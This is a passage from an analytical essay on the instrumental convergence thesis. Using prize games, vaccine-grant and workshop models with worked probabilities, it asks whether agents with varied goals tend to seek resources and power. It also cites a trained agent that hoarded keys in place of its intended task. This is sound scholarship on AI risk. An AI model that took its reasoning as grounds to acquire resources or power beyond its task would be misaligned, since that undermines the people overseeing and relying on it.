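*When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives*, an online essay, describes an extreme case in which an agent's preferences can concern the complete history of everything it does and observes. Knowing that such preferences are VNM-coherent, meaning consistent enough for the expected-utility model to represent them, doesn't tell us what the agent is likely to do. An agent that shuffles its feet all day may prefer that history to every other.

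So rationality alone does not imply that an agent will acquire resources. The claim that agents will do so in most cases also assumes that they care mainly about results. That assumption is about agents' goals, and it is plausible for agents that people have built to produce something.

### Taking or waiting

In Gallow's game of daily prizes, a bias towards later choices remains even in a grand world, and Sia still passes up the first of five prizes four times in five.

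Gallow explains this in two ways, because philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should make a series of choices. A *resolute* agent picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it. Four of the five plans begin with waiting, so her favourite probably does too. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what she will want to do later and chooses her first step accordingly. She compares the first prize with the best of the other four, and the first prize is unlikely to be better.

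Taking a prize ends Sia's choices, which matters if she cares about her whole history. If she made as many choices after taking the first prize as after waiting, both first steps would lead to the same number of histories, and neither would have an advantage. Resources therefore produce this bias only if they give an agent more choices than it would otherwise have.

More choices can also come with more danger. Suppose Sia can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of the available plans begin with playing, so a resolute Sia with random desires will probably play. Gallow uses this example to show that a bias towards possible later choices isn't a bias towards staying alive. The example works only if Sia can care about how many rounds she plays. If she cared only about whether she ended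 up alive, she would stay safe whenever she preferred life to death.

Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false", because for most items on Bostrom's list there are decisions in which a random agent is no more likely than not to pursue them. That refutes the claim that agents will pursue resources in every decision, but Bostrom made the claim only for a wide range of situations. To show that the thesis either holds or fails in most situations, we would need a way of counting situations, and Gallow says there is no natural one.

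They also have to show that acquisition is likely, not just likelier than some alternative. Gallow points out that someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either.

### Why a ranking by power won't settle it

Tarsney's Proposition 5 is that we can't use any ranking of all the positions an agent might be in by how much power they give to predict, for every distribution of goals that treats outcomes alike, that agents will usually choose the higher-ranked position. If such a ranking existed, an acquisition would be worthwhile for most goals whenever it led to a higher-ranked position, with all its costs taken into account.

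The proof uses a choice between two kinds of power. Suppose the agent in the laboratory can choose one of two grants. The first would let it rule out any one vaccine, leaving a 50% chance of each of the other two. The second would let it raise the chance of any one vaccine to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others.

| Value of the three vaccines to the agent | Expected utility if it can rule one out | Expected utility if it can raise one |
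|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The first agent is easy to please and should choose the power to rule one vaccine out, while the second is hard to please and should choose the power to raise one. Nearly all random agents will therefore choose the same power if they are drawn from a distribution in which nearly all are of the same sort, but which power they choose depends on the sort. A ranking of the two powers that works for a distribution of mostly easy-to-please agents will fail for one of mostly hard-to-please agents, even though both distributions treat the three vaccines alike.

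Tarsney considers a natural measure of power, which is the highest probability the agent could give a set of outcomes, averaged over all such sets. By this measure, the power to rule out a vaccine scores 0.69 and the power to raise the chance of one scores 0.65. Agents that are hard to please would still choose the power to raise the chance, despite its lower score.

We can make a prediction if we know more about the distribution. If each vaccine's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others, two-thirds of random agents will choose to rule one out. So prediction is still possible despite Proposition 5, but it requires facts about goals, not just facts about power. This matters for acquisition because an agent that spends time or money on resources usually gives up some options to gain others, as it does when choosing between the two grants.

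### Waiting at a price

Gallow's prizes give another simple case of the calculation that Tarsney leaves open, this time with a definite cost instead of a chance of failure. Neither Gallow nor Tarsney works it out.

Suppose an agent can take one prize now or pay a cost *c* to choose the best of *n* later prizes. It knows what each prize is worth to it, and all the values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Let *u* be the value of the prize it can have now and *m* the value of the best later one. The agent should wait if

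*m* − *c* > *u*

For any *m* greater than *c*, the chance that *u* is small enough is *m* − *c*. The best of *n* prizes has the probability density *nm*ⁿ⁻¹, so the overall chance of waiting is

∫ (*m* − *c*) *nm*ⁿ⁻¹ d*m*, from *m* = *c* to *m* = 1

which equals

*n*/(*n* + 1) − *c* + *c*ⁿ⁺¹/(*n* + 1)

| Later prizes | No cost | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.3 | *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
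| 4 | 80% | 70% | 50% | 30.6% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90% | 70% | 50% |

With four later prizes, a cost *c* of 0.3 is enough to remove the bias towards waiting. With unlimited prizes, the chance of waiting is 1 − *c*, because the agent can be sure of a prize worth 1. Going from four prizes to an unlimited number raises the chance of waiting by 20 percentage points, about as much as lowering the cost by 0.2. If the cost is more than half the distance between the worst possible prize and the best, most agents should take the first prize, however many others they could have had.

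Risk has a similar effect. If waiting is free but has a probability *f* of leaving the agent with nothing, the chance that it waits is (1 − *f*) × *n*/(*n* + 1). With four later prizes (*n* = 4), the chance falls to 50% when *f* is 37.5%.

### Who minds waiting?

The calculation assumes that every agent dislikes waiting. It also assumes that this dislike is equally strong for all agents, measured on each agent's own scale of values, whichever prizes they like.

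Gallow would probably object that if we know nothing about what Sia wants, we don't know that she dislikes waiting. In a grand-world version of the game, each world includes the wait, so its random value reflects how much Sia values the prize and the delay together. The chance that she waits for one of the four later prizes then stays at 80%, however long the wait is.

That would be an odd result for a critic of resource-seeking to rely on, because it means that the time spent acquiring resources doesn't, on average, count against acquiring them. Gallow's remark about not trying to become a billionaire is convincing because we know that people have other things to do with forty years, but we don't know this about a random Sia.

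We can also let feelings about waiting vary, so that half of all agents dislike the wait by 0.3 and half like it by 0.3. With four later prizes, 50% of the first group and about 97% of the second wait, so the overall chance of waiting is 73%. This fits Tarsney's suggestion about agents with strong feelings for or against seeking power. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, we should consider it no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it, so random agents might still choose the more powerful position more often than not.

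For agents that care only about results, however, costs don't cancel out in this way. In the workshop, an hour spent looking for a machine is an hour without production, so every agent that wants more units loses by it, whether or not it likes looking. For such agents, it is more realistic to assume that the cost always counts against acquiring resources, although its size will vary between agents.

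Actual AI systems may also have feelings, or something that works like feelings, about acquisition itself, and training needn't make these cancel out either. Thorstad mentions an agent trained to open chests with keys. It developed a goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. The extra keys were worth nothing for the task its designers intended. Designers could also train an agent to dislike taking things without permission. In both cases, the agent's behaviour would depend more on its training than on any count of possible goals.

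### At least one bargain

The some-bargain claim is much easier to satisfy. Arbital compares the real world to a very complicated game in which a highly capable player must first choose between "Gather more resources later" and "Never gather any more resources later". It argues that we can be fairly confident the player would choose the first, even if we can't guess how it would gather them.

If the first move only leaves the player free to gather resources, it is hard to object to making it. The player loses nothing, because it can still decide never to gather any, and it gains if even one acquisition in the game turns out to be worthwhile. The move is more doubtful if it commits the player to gathering resources. In that case, Sia should refuse it if her only task is to fetch the milk and nothing on the way would help her.

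The some-bargain claim can be true even when the most-cases claim is false. Suppose an agent has 50 opportunities to acquire something, each with an independent 5% chance of being worth its cost. A typical opportunity isn't worth taking, but there is a 92% chance that at least one is. Similarly, a supermarket customer may find only twenty products worth buying out of the thousands on the shelves.

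For the same reason, we can infer very little from the claim about how much an agent will acquire. It holds for an agent that picks up one coin in its life and for one that takes apart a solar system. If charging a battery counts as acquiring energy, it holds for nearly every robot every day. A "compatible cheap lunch", in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's sense, would be worth taking for any agent that could use what it yielded, but whether such lunches exist, and how large they are, is again an empirical question.

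### What agents would pay

The second part of the maximum-price claim, that cheaper resources mean more acquisition, is nearly a truism on its own. If any good, whether electricity or birthday candles, becomes cheaper and nothing else changes, the expected utility of acquiring it goes up, so an agent that would have acquired it before still will.

The first part distinguishes the claim about resources from the one about candles. If only one random agent in a thousand has a use for candles, the other 999 have a maximum price of zero, and making candles cheaper won't affect them. The claim about resources is that almost every agent would give up something to get them. This is close to the original weak thesis, since an agent that would be better off with a resource should usually accept a small enough cost or risk to get it, as in Tarsney's gamble.

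The "something" that an agent would give up for more resources may be very little. Both agents in the vaccine laboratory would give up something for the larger budget, but if trying for it carries a 5% risk of losing everything, only one of them will try.

A demand curve shows how much people buy at each price, and we can draw a rough one for the workshop. Suppose the agent has 100 hours, as before, and can keep adding machines, but gets no more than it needs to do as well as it can.

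| Hours to get each machine | Machines acquired if it wants as many units as possible | Machines acquired if it wants at least 150 units | Machines acquired if it wants at least 80 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

As the time needed to get an extra machine falls from 60 hours to 5, the agent that wants as many units as possible goes from getting no extra machines to getting nine. The agent that wants 150 units never gets more than one, and the agent that wants 80 gets none, which makes it one of the exceptions that "almost every" allows for.

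The maximum-price claim is therefore more useful than the truism or the some-bargain claim, and less likely to be false than the most-cases claim. We can use it to predict what happens if the costs of getting resources become low, without assuming that they are low now. It would be false if large numbers of agents with ordinary goals turned down resources that cost them almost nothing, and an experimenter could check this by lowering the cost step by step.

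The weak thesis leaves open how much agents will acquire. Thorstad objects to predictions of catastrophe because an agent that seeks a better position to achieve its goals might want to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. We can't tell how much it will acquire until we know what would satisfy it. An agent that wants only green tea would probably buy a kettle, and might buy a spare in case the first broke, but that wouldn't be a reason to buy a thousand.

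The prediction also holds only if nothing else changes when resources become easier to get. When the workshop agent became twice as fast at finding a machine but ten times as productive, the time needed to find one fell from 20 hours to 10. But the longest search worth making fell from 50 hours to about 9, so the agent stopped looking.
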